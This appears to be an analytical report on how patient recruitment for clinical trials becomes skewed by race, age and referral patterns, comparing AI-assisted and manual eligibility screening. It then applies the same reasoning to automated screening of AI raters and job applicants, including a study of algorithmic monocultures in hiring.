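The researchers chose names at random within each group, so no screening tool or doctor could have caused these gaps. Minority patients made up 17% of the 5,302 people eligible for the trial. If the hospital had messaged all the eligible patients and each group had replied at the rate seen among those contacted, minority patients would have made up only about 9% of those interested.

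The difference between 15% and 12% could easily be due to chance, so the trial gives no good evidence that $20 helps. It doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the researchers had planned the comparison to detect an increase of ten percentage points. Among minority patients, interest was 13% with the offer and 7% without it, while among white patients it barely changed. This difference could also be due to chance, but would be worth testing in a larger trial.

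It is less clear at which step the racial gap arose. The paper reports that, among people who opened the message, 40% of white patients and 22% of minority patients were interested, which would mean that unread messages don't fully explain the gap. But those percentages are based on a total of 507 openers, and only 471 people opened the message. Other counts in the paper are also inconsistent, so the overall rates from its abstract, used in the table, are safer than any breakdown by step.

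The trial probably understates the problem, because everyone in it had a portal account, and the same group had earlier found that minority patients were less likely to have one. But the trial invited people to a survey, and they might weigh an offer of treatment more carefully.

### Portal, email or the doctor's office

Invitations to real studies show a similar drop-off. *Response to Electronic Health Record Patient Portal–Based Clinical Study Invitations* (Navar, Esselink and colleagues, 2025) followed 84,062 people who received portal messages about 23 studies at a medical center in Dallas. About 65% of the center's active patients had a portal account. The table applies the center's rates to 1,000 eligible patients, assuming they are as likely as other patients to have an account.

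| What happens | Patients |
|---|---|
| Has no portal account | 350 |
| Has an account but doesn't open the message | 424 |
| Opens it but doesn't express interest | 178 |
| Expresses interest but doesn't enrol | 39 |
| Enrols | 9 |

More than three-quarters of these patients never see the invitation. If a model for predicting willingness counted every non-reply as a refusal, those refusals would include the 424 unopened messages.

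Black and Hispanic patients in Dallas were less likely to open the message, but those who did were about as interested as other patients. This differs from the Siteman result, which came from far fewer people. *Transforming research recruitment* is consistent with the Dallas result, since Black patients and men who replied were more likely than others to be interested. The age pattern was also different in Dallas, where younger patients were less likely to open the message. Even among people who had expressed interest, Black patients and men were less likely to enrol.

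Changing how people are invited can raise the response rate without making it more even across groups. *Comparing survey delivery methods in healthcare* randomly assigned patients to get a survey invitation by email or through a patient portal. The response rate was 15.9% by email and 12.3% through the portal, perhaps because patients had to log in to the portal first. Across the study, patients who were white, female or recent users of the health system were still more likely to reply.

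Many more patients accept when they are asked in person, but the doctor is again choosing whom to ask. In *A pedometer-based walking intervention with and without email counseling in general practice*, family doctors invited patients during routine visits, and only about half refused. In an earlier walking trial that invited patients systematically, 85% refused or didn't reply. But the doctors in the pedometer trial approached only a small proportion of their eligible patients, and those who joined were heavier than the researchers had expected, which suggests that the doctors had picked people they thought needed the exercise.

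A study can have a high acceptance rate even when few eligible people join. If doctors invite a tenth of eligible patients and half accept, 5% of eligible patients join. If a letter reaches all eligible patients and 15% accept, three times as many join.

Staff can limit this discretion by asking people in a fixed order. For *Mixed-Methods Approach*, researchers at a California breast cancer clinic approached 205 women in the order they arrived, and only 24 declined to fill in a questionnaire. Of the women who completed it, 52% were non-Hispanic white, the same share as among the clinic's cancer patients. However, a questionnaire is a small request, and staff had already approached all these women about earlier studies.

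Sites often prefer the easier method of contacting past trial participants. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents rated it a high-yield way to find people, more than for any other method. If earlier trials had too few older or minority patients, recruiting this way repeats the shortage in the next trial.

### Losses at the invitation and at the formal assessment

The gaps at Siteman are much larger than those Lees and colleagues found at the formal assessment. If 34% of white patients fail the assessment, Lees and colleagues' estimate implies that about 35% of Black patients do, so Black patients would pass 98% as often as white patients. At Siteman, Black patients expressed interest only 39% as often.

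The contrast is similar for age. Each extra decade reduced a person's chance of passing the assessment by less than 1%, but Siteman patients aged 65 and over expressed interest only 58% as often as younger patients.

The two sources cover different people: Lees and colleagues left out cancer trials, and Siteman treated only cancer patients. Comparing them therefore can't show how much each step contributes to the shortage in any one trial. The assessment data are also limited, because the researchers didn't know why people failed and couldn't check whether patients who spoke little English failed more often. People with fewer other illnesses appeared slightly more likely to fail, which the researchers attributed to staff recording medical histories less fully for people who weren't going to enrol.

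Even so, the differences at the assessment are small enough that inviting more people from a missing group should raise enrolment from that group. If a site gets twice as many of them to the assessment, it should enrol nearly twice as many.

### Refusing and not being asked

When researchers count what people do when offered a place in a trial, they mostly find small differences between minority patients and other patients. Yet a common explanation for why minority patients are missing from trials is that they say no. There are serious reasons to expect this, including the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

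Wendler, Kington and colleagues (2005), in *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?*, collected the decisions of more than 70,000 people invited to 20 studies. In the ten trials of non-surgical treatments and similar interventions, 45.3% of African Americans, 41.8% of non-Hispanic white people and 55.9% of Hispanic people consented. Only the difference between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people was statistically significant. Unger, Hershman and colleagues (2020), in *When Offered to Participate*, found a similar pattern among American cancer patients. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, 58.4% of Black patients and 55.1% of white patients agreed to join. The difference between treatment sites was larger, with 58.4% of patients agreeing at academic centers and 45.0% at community centers.

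The number of people invited differed far more between groups than the rate of consent did. One heart surgery trial in Wendler and colleagues' review invited 2,065 non-Hispanic white patients and 30 patients from all minority groups combined. If all 30 had accepted and half of the white patients had refused, minorities would still have made up about 3% of the trial.

Similar acceptance rates don't quite prove equal willingness. If doctors approach only minority patients who seem keen, acceptance will look high because those likely to refuse were never asked. A better test is to ask everyone. In *Video intervention increases participation of black breast cancer patients in therapeutic trials*, staff approached all 54 patients for whom a trial was available, and 39 (72%) signed a consent form. Of the 15 who declined, eight cited lack of time and one cited suspicion about the researchers' motives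 because of race. All 54 had already agreed to watch a video about trials, so they may have been unusually open to research.

The strongest evidence against the "not asked" explanation comes from a national survey. *Demographic and Health Behavior Factors Associated With Clinical Trial Invitation and Participation* (Williams, Senft Everson and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 3,689 American adults about whether they had ever been invited to a trial. Black respondents had 1.85 times the odds of white respondents of having been invited, but only 0.28 times the odds of taking part once invited. The second figure is very uncertain (interval 0.09 to 0.87) because only 90 Black respondents reported an invitation. The survey also relied on memory and didn't separate a doctor's personal offer from other kinds of invitation, which may partly explain why its results conflict with other evidence.

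The same survey supports the "not asked" explanation for people in rural areas. Their odds of receiving an invitation were a third of city dwellers' odds, but 12 of the 16 who received one took part.

Willingness can also differ between minority groups. The paper *Asian Americans are less willing than other racial groups to participate in health research* reports one such difference, and Asian patients in Dallas who opened the message were less likely to be interested.

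For Black and Hispanic patients, the records of actual offers are stronger evidence than the survey because they cover many more decisions and don't depend on memory. Based on these records, refusal is unlikely to be the main cause of the shortage of these patients in trials that recruit in person. The records are much less informative about portal recruitment, where "no response" can mean that a patient never saw the message or that they read it and decided against the study.

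## Automated and manual screening compared

Doctors and coordinators also skew samples, so a hospital choosing screening software needs to know whether the software would skew them more or less than the staff and referrals it replaces. Few studies compare the two directly, and most of those that do focus more on how many eligible patients each method finds than on who those patients are.

### The RECTIFIER trial

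The strongest comparison is a randomised trial of RECTIFIER, the language-model tool for reading patients' notes. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the trial while recruiting for a study of heart failure care, and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in February 2025.

Slides by one of the researchers, Blood (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*, describe the set-up. A database query first selected patients aged 18 to 90 who had been diagnosed with heart failure, had a recent measurement of heart function, had seen a doctor in the group within two years and spoke English or Spanish. The other 13 criteria, one for inclusion and 12 for exclusion, depended on free-text notes.

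RECTIFIER has a written question for each of these criteria. It searches a patient's notes, and the language model GPT-4 answers the questions from the passages retrieved. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Screens Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trial Eligibility* reports that patients in an earlier test had an average of 120 notes. Blood estimates that the method would cost about 150 times as much without the search step.

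If the search misses a passage, the model doesn't receive it. Because 12 of the 13 questions were about exclusions, a missed passage would usually let through an ineligible patient, whom staff could catch later. Patients with sparse records were more at risk of being dropped by the database query, which required recent tests and visits. The trial can't show how many patients the query dropped, because it removed them before randomisation.

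The researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to AI-assisted or manual screening and gave staff the same number of hours each week for each group. In the AI group, staff briefly checked only the charts that RECTIFIER had passed. In the manual group, they read the charts themselves. Callers then phoned patients to invite them, without knowing which method had found them. The table combines figures from Blood, Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* and HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025).

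| | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The main outcome was the time until staff confirmed that a patient was eligible. At any given point, staff were confirming eligibility in the AI group at 1.78 times the rate in the manual group. The ratio for enrolment was 1.79. More than 90% of the eligible patients in each group did not enrol, so most of the losses came after screening.

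Blood also breaks down the share found eligible by patient group.

| | Manual | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| White | 21.6% | 22.4% |
| Black | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Asian | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| Hispanic | 9.4% | 18.3% |
| Non-Hispanic | 21.7% | 21.9% |
| Women | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Men | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| Most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods | 24.2% | 23.7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. There is no breakdown by age, which would have been useful because the trial's patients averaged 75.

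Most of the rates in the breakdown are close to 21% for both methods, although the overall rates were 20.4% for RECTIFIER and 12.7% for manual screening. The breakdown probably counts only patients whose charts someone had reviewed. If so, staff in the manual group reviewed only about 1,300 of their 2,234 charts, while the AI group reviewed nearly all of its charts. RECTIFIER would then have found more eligible patients mainly by covering more charts, since a reviewed chart was about equally likely to yield an eligible patient under either method.

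Screening faster doesn't by itself make a sample more or less skewed, because the bias depends only on people's relative chances of selection. Speed changes those chances only if staff who run out of time have read certain patients' charts first, such as those of patients with an appointment that week.

The gap for Hispanic patients is the largest in the table and would matter if it were real. But the trial included only 224 Hispanic patients, and the manual figure of 9.4% probably represents about six people. Mass General Brigham reports no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity among those who enrolled, but only 54 people did. Based on the shares of Black and Hispanic patients in the trial, about three of the 54 would have been Black and three Hispanic. The researchers would have needed about 800 enrolled patients in each screening group to have an 80% chance of detecting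 a fall in the Black share from 5.6% to 2.8%.

The trial is therefore good evidence that RECTIFIER speeds up recruitment, but weak evidence about whether it makes recruitment more or less fair. Blood's conclusion that such tools can promote equitable recruitment goes further than the data support. He and two other researchers on the trial hold shares in the company AIwithCare, and he lists a pending patent on using retrieval methods with medical data.

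### Where the time saving comes from

In another randomised comparison, staff reviewed cancer patients' charts with or without AI help. Parikh summarises the results, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*. Staff who used the software were 76% accurate, compared with 71% for those without it, and both groups took about 37 minutes per chart. The records were retrospective, so the study measured how well staff read charts, not whom they would have recruited.

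The two results are compatible because staff used the software differently. In the RECTIFIER trial, they opened only the charts that the software had passed. In the cancer study, Parikh suggests, the software helped staff find information faster, but they used the time saved to check its answers. Much of the time saved by screening software therefore probably comes from not opening rejected charts, but then nobody notices when the software misses an eligible patient. This is only an inference, since the studies used different software for different diseases, but a hospital that wants staff to catch missed patients should expect to save less time.

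Checking by staff also has limits. Parikh reports that where the software was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than those who worked without it. The software raised staff accuracy on tumour biomarkers from 81% to 91% but lowered it on performance status, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily activities. Mistakes about performance status could matter most for frail patients, since many cancer trials exclude people who score badly on it.

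Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* adds that the software alone was less accurate than staff. It also warns that screening errors fall more heavily on under-represented groups, whose records are often more fragmented, but gives no accuracy figures by group. Mendel.ai, which makes such software, funded the study, though Winship says the company had no role in the design or analysis. The American Society of Clinical Oncology's disclosure page, *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*, lists Parikh's stock, consulting work and research funding from the company.

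CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* reports accuracy by group for another cancer-matching system, using F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The largest gap, about seven points, was between white and Black patients and fell within the ten-point limit the researchers had set. The article attributes the gap mainly to fragmented histories and missing data, not to the model. Knowing the cause helps in deciding what to fix, but patients are passed over either way. Staff would work from the same incomplete records, so without a manual comparison nobody can tell whether the software widened or narrowed the disparity.

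Manual screening is also an unreliable standard. In *Translating evidence into practice*, the adapted TrialGPT found 9 of 11 eligible patients, while manual screening found 4. Eleven patients are too few for a dependable rate, and manual sensitivity was 90.1% in the earlier RECTIFIER evaluation. Whether software "beats manual screening" therefore depends heavily on which staff it is compared with and how much time they had.

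### Referral bias

In the comparisons so far, staff and software worked from the same pool of patients, but in ordinary recruitment staff often see a much smaller pool. Lara Jehi, Cleveland Clinic's research information chief, explains in Fierce Healthcare's *Cleveland Clinic partners with Dyania Health for clinical trial recruitment with AI* that coordinators review the charts of patients in the office of the doctor they work for. Trejeeve Martyn, a cardiologist at the clinic, says in *AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials* (Borfitz, 2026) that doctors involved in a study think of enrolling the patients they happen to see, so most participants come from the centres where research is concentrated.

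This produces referral bias, in which a person's chance of selection depends on whether someone has referred them to the right specialist. The 68-year-old woman with heart failure may be a perfect candidate, but if only her family doctor treats her, no coordinator will open her chart.

Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for the heart-failure trial, and 300 of them see a specialist while 700 don't. Staff find 90% of the specialists' patients but only 5% of the others, who come to them through occasional referrals. Software searches everyone's records but reads them less well than staff do, particularly family doctors' shorter notes.

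| | Chance of being found, specialist's patients | Chance of being found, others | People found | Share seeing a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and referrals | 90% | 5% | 305 | 89% |
| Software | 80% | 50% | 590 | 41% |

The true share of specialists' patients is 30%, so both lists over-represent them, but the software's list is much closer. A mediocre reader with access to every record can produce a less skewed sample than an excellent reader who sees only one clinic's patients. The software loses this advantage if it searches only that clinic's records.

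### The Cleveland Clinic study

Martyn and his colleagues tested Synapsis AI, software from the company Dyania Health, during recruitment for a trial in transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a form of heart failure in which a misfolded protein stiffens the heart. The software combines coded fields with a language model that reads notes.

According to Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility*, a filter first selected 1,476 patients with diagnosis codes related to amyloid disease. The AI software then took six days to assess them against 32 criteria, marking each criterion "accept", "reject", "borderline" or "missing information". An investigator reviewed patients who had one or two criteria marked "borderline" or "missing information" and met all the others.

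The software proposed 46 patients, but only four clearly met every criterion with no missing data. Rejecting everyone with missing data or a borderline result would have excluded the other 42, of whom the investigators judged 39 to be appropriate matches. After the investigators set aside borderline cases and people unsuitable for reasons outside the protocol, 30 patients were ready to recruit.

Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Driven Chart Review Accurately Identifies Potential Rare Disease Trial Participants* (2026) compares the patients identified by AI with the 14 whom staff had found in the usual way. The counts by race and specialist below are calculated from its percentages.

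| | Software, about a week | Usual recruitment, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 30 | 14 |
| Black | 11 (37%) | 1 (7%) |
| Already connected to a heart failure specialist | 18 (60%) | 13 (93%) |
| Enrolled | 7 | 10 |

Usual recruitment had missed 29 of the 30 candidates the software found. The lower share with a specialist would be expected if a wider search reduces referral bias. The racial difference could also matter medically, because Black patients in the United States are more likely to carry a gene variant that causes this disease, as Borfitz notes.

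But the 7% represents only one patient out of 14. If staff had found one more Black patient in place of someone else, the figure would have been 14%. A standard exact test comparing 11 of 30 with 1 of 14 gives a probability of about 0.07 that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The evidence for the difference in specialist care is a little stronger, with a probability of about 0.04.

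The software also had the advantage of starting three months after staff, who by then had found many of the specialists' patients. Any second search, even a manual one, would tend to find people with fewer links to specialists. Running both methods from the start would have been a fairer test, as would giving another team of staff a week to search the same 1,476 records.

Usual recruitment and the software together found about 43 different people, of whom just over a quarter were Black. This is a better estimate of what the hospital gained by adding the software. However, neither report gives the racial make-up of the 1,476 records, which would show whether a quarter is too few or too many. They also don't give the race of the people who enrolled. The site reached its recruitment goal after seven of the software's candidates had joined, so the remaining 23 had no effect on the sample.

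The search didn't remove referral bias entirely. The filter kept only patients with an amyloid-related code, so it still excluded those whose doctors had never suspected the disease. Borfitz reports that specialists increasingly regard the disease as an unrecognised cause of heart failure in older adults.

The software in the study answered 96.2% of questions correctly, but with 77 questions per patient, it averaged about three mistakes per patient. It answered every question correctly for only 12 of the 100 patients in the sample. Doctors read 200 of the 1,446 rejected files and found that two rejections were wrong, which the clinic reports as a negative predictive value of 99%.

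Even a 1% error rate among the 1,446 patients the software rejected means about 14 people were wrongly rejected, compared with 43 whom it correctly proposed. If those 14 were eligible, the software's sensitivity was about 75%. This estimate is based on only two observed errors, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 45% to 96%. The researchers still deserve credit for reading rejected files, since few recruitment studies do.

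Cleveland Clinic has invested in Dyania Health and says that it may benefit from sales of the software.

### A query at a safety-net hospital

A simple database query can also reach patients whom trials often miss, if a hospital runs it where they already get care. In *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial*, Alkhafaji, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied such a query at JPS Health Network in Fort Worth, Texas. JPS is a safety-net system, meaning it treats many people with little or no insurance.

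The hospital's IT team wrote a query for a trial of a hormone treatment meant to stop high-risk breast cancer from returning. The query checked only coded fields, so it couldn't read the scanned pathology reports that showed tumour size and grade. It flagged 123 patients. Staff read all their files and found 18 eligible, a positive predictive value of 15%.

| | Patients | Hispanic | Black | Non-Hispanic white | Prefer Spanish |
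|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a breast cancer diagnosis | 829 | 29% | 30% | 31% | 18% |
| Flagged by the query | 123 | 39% | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Flagged and eligible | 18 | 67% | 17% | 6% | 44% |
| Enrolled | 8 | 75% | 13% | 13% | 50% |

Six of the eight people who enrolled were Hispanic. The Hispanic share rose most when staff checked eligibility, not when the software ran. Most patients they excluded had tumours too low-risk for the trial, so Hispanic patients at JPS may have had more high-risk cancers. In that case, a sample with the same Hispanic share as all 829 patients would have misrepresented the people the treatment was for.

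The hospital's preparations may also have helped. Consent forms were available in Spanish from the start, and Spanish speakers or interpreters contacted patients who needed them. Five of the eight Spanish-speaking patients whom staff approached consented, compared with four of the 12 English-speaking patients. The query excluded the 7% of patients who preferred other languages, because the hospital had no approved materials for them. It also excluded people who had not seen a JPS cancer doctor in the past year.

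Doctors found three eligible patients whom the query had missed, two because a code for the type of tumour was absent and one because her medication list was incomplete. The query had therefore found 18 of the 21 known eligible patients, or 86%. This probably overstates its sensitivity, because nobody systematically read the files of the roughly 700 patients it had not flagged. If u eligible patients escaped both the query and the doctors, then

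sensitivity = 18 / (21 + u)

If just 2% of the unflagged patients were eligible, that would be 14 people, including the three whom doctors found. Sensitivity would then be 18 out of 32, or 56%. Both methods also miss women who have stopped attending, because the query requires a recent visit and doctors have no chance to notice patients they don't see. Alkhafaji and colleagues recognise the problem and decline to call the 86% a sensitivity.

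The researchers also had no comparison group. In five earlier trials, the hospital had relied mainly on doctors' referrals, screened 45 patients and enrolled one. The researchers rightly avoid comparing the new result with this record, though it would look impressive. The trials differed, and the new one had two half-time staff of its own.

### When software finds everyone and staff choose

A German study shows how much staff can skew a sample after software has identified potential participants. In *A clinical trial alert tool to recruit large patient samples*, Heinemann, Thüring and colleagues (2011) installed software in 25 general practices for a survey on osteoporosis. The software displayed a reminder whenever staff opened the record of a woman aged 60 or over or a man aged 70 or over. Staff could dismiss the reminder, record a reason to exclude the patient, or invite the patient to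 take part. Nurses received €10 for each person they surveyed.

The software used only age and sex, so gaps in diagnoses or test results didn't affect whom it identified. In four practices where the researchers checked it against the full database, it had recorded an average of 91% of the patients it should have. Across all 25 practices, it identified 16,067 people, but staff left the reminders for 10,906 of them unresolved. Staff invited 1,913 people, and 1,526 took part.

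| | Identified by software | Invited by staff | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, as a share of all patients | 28% | 21% | 19% |
| Aged 80 or over, as a share of women | 38% | 22% | 21% |

The middle column combines people who refused and people who took part. For both groups, most of the loss came before they were invited. Some of the loss among older women was legitimate, because staff could exclude people who were housebound or unable to communicate in German, and 58% of the women they excluded were 80 or over. Invited men were also more likely to refuse than invited women (30% compared with 18%).

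Heinemann and colleagues call the selection bias slight, which seems an understatement, since the share of women aged 80 or over fell by almost half. But their tool made the loss measurable because it recorded everyone staff could have invited. Ordinary manual recruitment leaves no such list. The practices that took part were also a selected group, drawn from the 490 that the researchers had approached. At least one author was affiliated with the company that programmed the software.

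A hospital could bypass staff by messaging every eligible patient through its portal, but the groups that respond least would then be under-represented instead.

### The studies on one scale

In October 2026, So Hee Ahn presented a more recent, prospective study of automated screening for a national prostate cancer trial at a symposium of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The software was neurosymbolic, meaning that it combined a neural network with explicit rules. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Neuroymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (2026) reports that the software made the group of patients considered eligible more diverse, but gives no figures.

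BiotechHunter's *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction* reproduces a registry entry for what is probably the same study, with 300 participants and Mendel's software. Staff would start with patients who had an appointment with a relevant doctor in the next two months, and the software would rank them by how many criteria they met. The appointment rule would keep much of the referral bias. The software could also rank people with sparse records lower, unless it treats a criterion with missing data differently from one the patient doesn't meet.

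| Study | Compared with | Whose make-up it reports | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECTIFIER trial, Blood | Staff, by random assignment | People found eligible | Researchers hold shares in a related company |
| Synapsis AI, Cleveland Clinic | Usual recruitment, which began three months earlier | Candidates ready to recruit | The clinic has invested in the vendor |
| Breast cancer query, Alkhafaji and colleagues | Nobody | People flagged, eligible and enrolled | The hospital wrote its own query |
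| Practice alerts, Heinemann and colleagues | Nobody | People identified, invited and enrolled | An author's affiliation was the software company |
| Chart review, Parikh | Staff without AI, by random assignment | Nobody | The vendor funded the study, and Parikh has ties to it |
| Prostate cancer screening, ASCO AI in Oncology | Not stated | People considered eligible, without figures | Probably used the software of a vendor with ties to the interviewer, Parikh |

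None of these studies gives figures on the make-up of enrolled participants for both automated and manual screening. The two that followed patients' characteristics through to enrolment did not include manual screening for comparison. The clearest claims of greater diversity come from studies that have links to a vendor and are either small or reported in little detail.

The likely effect of new software therefore depends on what it replaces. If staff already read every potentially eligible patient's chart, the RECTIFIER trial suggests that the software would mainly save time, with no clear change in who is found. If recruitment depends on a few specialists' patients, searching all records should reduce the skew toward those patients, even if the software makes more reading errors than staff, provided someone then invites the people it finds.

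## Automated screening of the people who rate and test AI systems

AI developers also use software to choose raters, who score, compare or label a system's outputs, and testers, who use or probe a system so that researchers can measure its behaviour or effects. If the software tends to pass over people who would have judged the system differently, the evaluation is biased in the same way as a trial with a skewed sample. Most of the evidence on this kind of screening comes from hiring, where similar software determines which applicants a recruiter considers.

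### How developers find raters and testers

Researchers can quickly recruit people to rate and test AI systems through an online panel such as Prolific, whose members sign up for paid studies. Researchers choose whom to reach by filtering members' profiles for criteria such as country or fluent languages.

For larger projects, developers turn to data-labelling firms. One such firm, Surge AI, has a workforce of about a million, according to *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), a company profile in the style of investment research. Another, Handshake, began as a recruiting platform for students and graduates, so raters drawn from its 18 million members would probably be younger and better educated than the public.

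Expert marketplaces supply doctors, lawyers, bankers and engineers to judge answers in their own fields. Mercor, one of the best known, had more than 30,000 experts in over 45 countries by October 2025 and paid them an average of $85 an hour. It claims to work with all of the top five AI labs.

Mercor's *New Application Steps* says an application can require a CV, work authorisation, an AI interview and a written assessment. In the interview, an AI voice agent spends about 20 minutes asking about the applicant's CV and skills and following up on the answers. Some applicants then meet a person. Mercor's job advertisement *EPM Recruiter* seeks interviewers to spend another 20 minutes with each shortlisted expert on behalf of "a leading AI lab" and mark each expert "advance", "hold" or "pass". Like trial coordinators, these interviewers see only the people on the shortlist.

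Its competitor micro1 works similarly. The company's *Sourcing, vetting, and training experts* describes an AI interview followed by a test of the labelling work itself in the applicant's speciality.

AI agents are taking over more of this process. micro1 describes its product Zara as a recruiter agent that finds, vets and qualifies people. AI can also run the study that follows. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), a virtual interviewer held half-hour conversations with 139 people. The researchers put the market cost at about $33 per person, including $10 for the participant and Prolific's fee. Human moderators cost so much that the researchers had them interview only 24 people. The researchers, not the AI, handled recruitment. If one agent did both the recruiting and the interviewing, someone would have to check its choices deliberately,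 because no human recruiter would be there to notice its mistakes in the course of the work.

### What replaces the medical record

| Record | What it contains | Nearest equivalent in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Panel profile | Members' answers to set questions | Coded fields |
| CV or LinkedIn profile | Jobs, degrees and skills, in the applicant's words | Free-text notes |
| AI interview | Video, transcript and a rating for each skill | A specialist's assessment |
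| Past task scores | How well earlier work met the client's standards | Earlier test results |

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes the interview report that micro1's software produces. A language model rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", and the report includes an overall score out of 100 and an automated check for cheating. Recruiters also get a link to the video and transcript but seldom use it, so they usually see only the model's summary of what the applicant said.

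Would-be raters have to create most of the record they are screened on, which takes time and equipment, whereas a patient's record grows whenever she sees a doctor. According to Mercor's *AI Interview*, mobile browsers don't work for its interviews. Its projects also require a desktop program that, according to Mercor, does not run on phones, iPads or Chromebooks. Someone whose only computer is a phone therefore can't be selected. This hardly matters if the project needs investment bankers, but it matters much more if the developer wants to know how well a chatbot serves people who use it on their phones.

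### Blank answers, different wording and convenient scores

The faults that skew trial recruitment can also occur here, though the evidence for them varies.

Prolific requires its members to state only their age and country of residence. Every other filter works only for members who have answered the relevant question, so a study may miss suitable people who left it blank. Prolific documents this gap, but the claim that it skews samples is inferred from trials.

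A panel's profile question may not mean quite the same as the researcher's. Prolific warns that members sometimes contradict their own profiles because the two questions use different words. For example, someone might answer "no" when a profile asks whether they use AI at work, then tell a researcher that they use a chatbot to draft emails. Prolific's *My participants don't match the prescreening I selected* suggests ways to avoid rejecting people over such differences. But a researcher never hears from suitable members whose profile answers kept them out of the study.

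The same problem probably affects CVs, though the evidence for this comes only from trials. For example, senior hospital doctors are usually called "consultants" in Britain and "attending physicians" in the United States, so a search for one title would miss people with the other.

Investment researchers at Sacra report that when an AI lab sends micro1 a new scoring guide, the company gives the work to its "highest-performing experts" and retrains its vetting algorithms on the new criteria. Kim describes a similar loop at Mercor, where performance data feed back into matching. Neither report shows how this affects who gets work. A score for past tasks could be a poor proxy for good judgement, as cost was for illness in the care programme. A rater who disagrees with the lab's guide for a sound reason may score badly and get less work, so later evaluations would include fewer people who share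 that view.

### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such software in use, examines a hiring tool with an obvious proxy target. Its data come from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants, and cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could not edit or block the research.

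Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model therefore measures how closely applicants play like current employees, which is not the same as how well they would do the job. It scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5, who make up 58.2% of applicants on average. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to review, so the researchers treat the other 41.8% as rejected.

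They tested the results against a standard from US employment law, the four-fifths rule. It compares the share of each group that gets through with the share for the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most successful group

A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. The company's researchers had earlier applied the rule to all applications together and found no cause for concern. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled the applications, but got a different result when they applied the rule to each position separately, as the law does.

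| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions that fail the rule for this group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Group's applicants who tried for at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |

If Black and Asian applicants for these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

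An average across jobs can hide such gaps even when no job favours the other group. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. The model for the first job recommends 70 white and 50 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.71, which fails. The model for the second recommends 60 and 58, a ratio of 0.97. Together, the models recommend 130 of the 200 white applicants and 108 of the 200 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.83, so the vendor passes. A marketplace that audited its AI interviewer across all its projects could likewise miss a problem in how it screens raters for one project.

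Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, and the researchers could test only positions where at least 30 applicants had done so. They think this led them to undercount the affected positions. They also corrected for testing many positions at once, which lowered the share of tested positions that failed the rule for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

### People whom every position rejects

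The second part of the study is about whether the software kept rejecting the same people. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the share of people whom all k positions reject would be

0.418^k

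which is about 3% for four positions and 0.02% for ten. The researchers' own baseline is more careful because it uses each position's actual rejection rate, but it also falls well short of what they observed.

In rare cases, applicants got the same score twice because they applied to two companies that used the same model. Different companies shared 42 of the models. More often, the models differed but used the same game results, because pymetrics keeps an applicant's game data for 330 days. Someone who plays badly on one day carries those results into every application for most of a year.

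The researchers contrast this with an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, in which the number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a vendor. The earlier study used CVs designed to appeal equally to employers, while real applicants vary in ability, and four recruiters may all reject a weak applicant even if they decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

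The researchers also simulated wider applications by drawing 1,000 applicants at random, 939 of whom they were able to run through 495 models. Every one of them got recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11%. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited the simulation to positions connected through other applicants to the jobs a person had actually chosen, the person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

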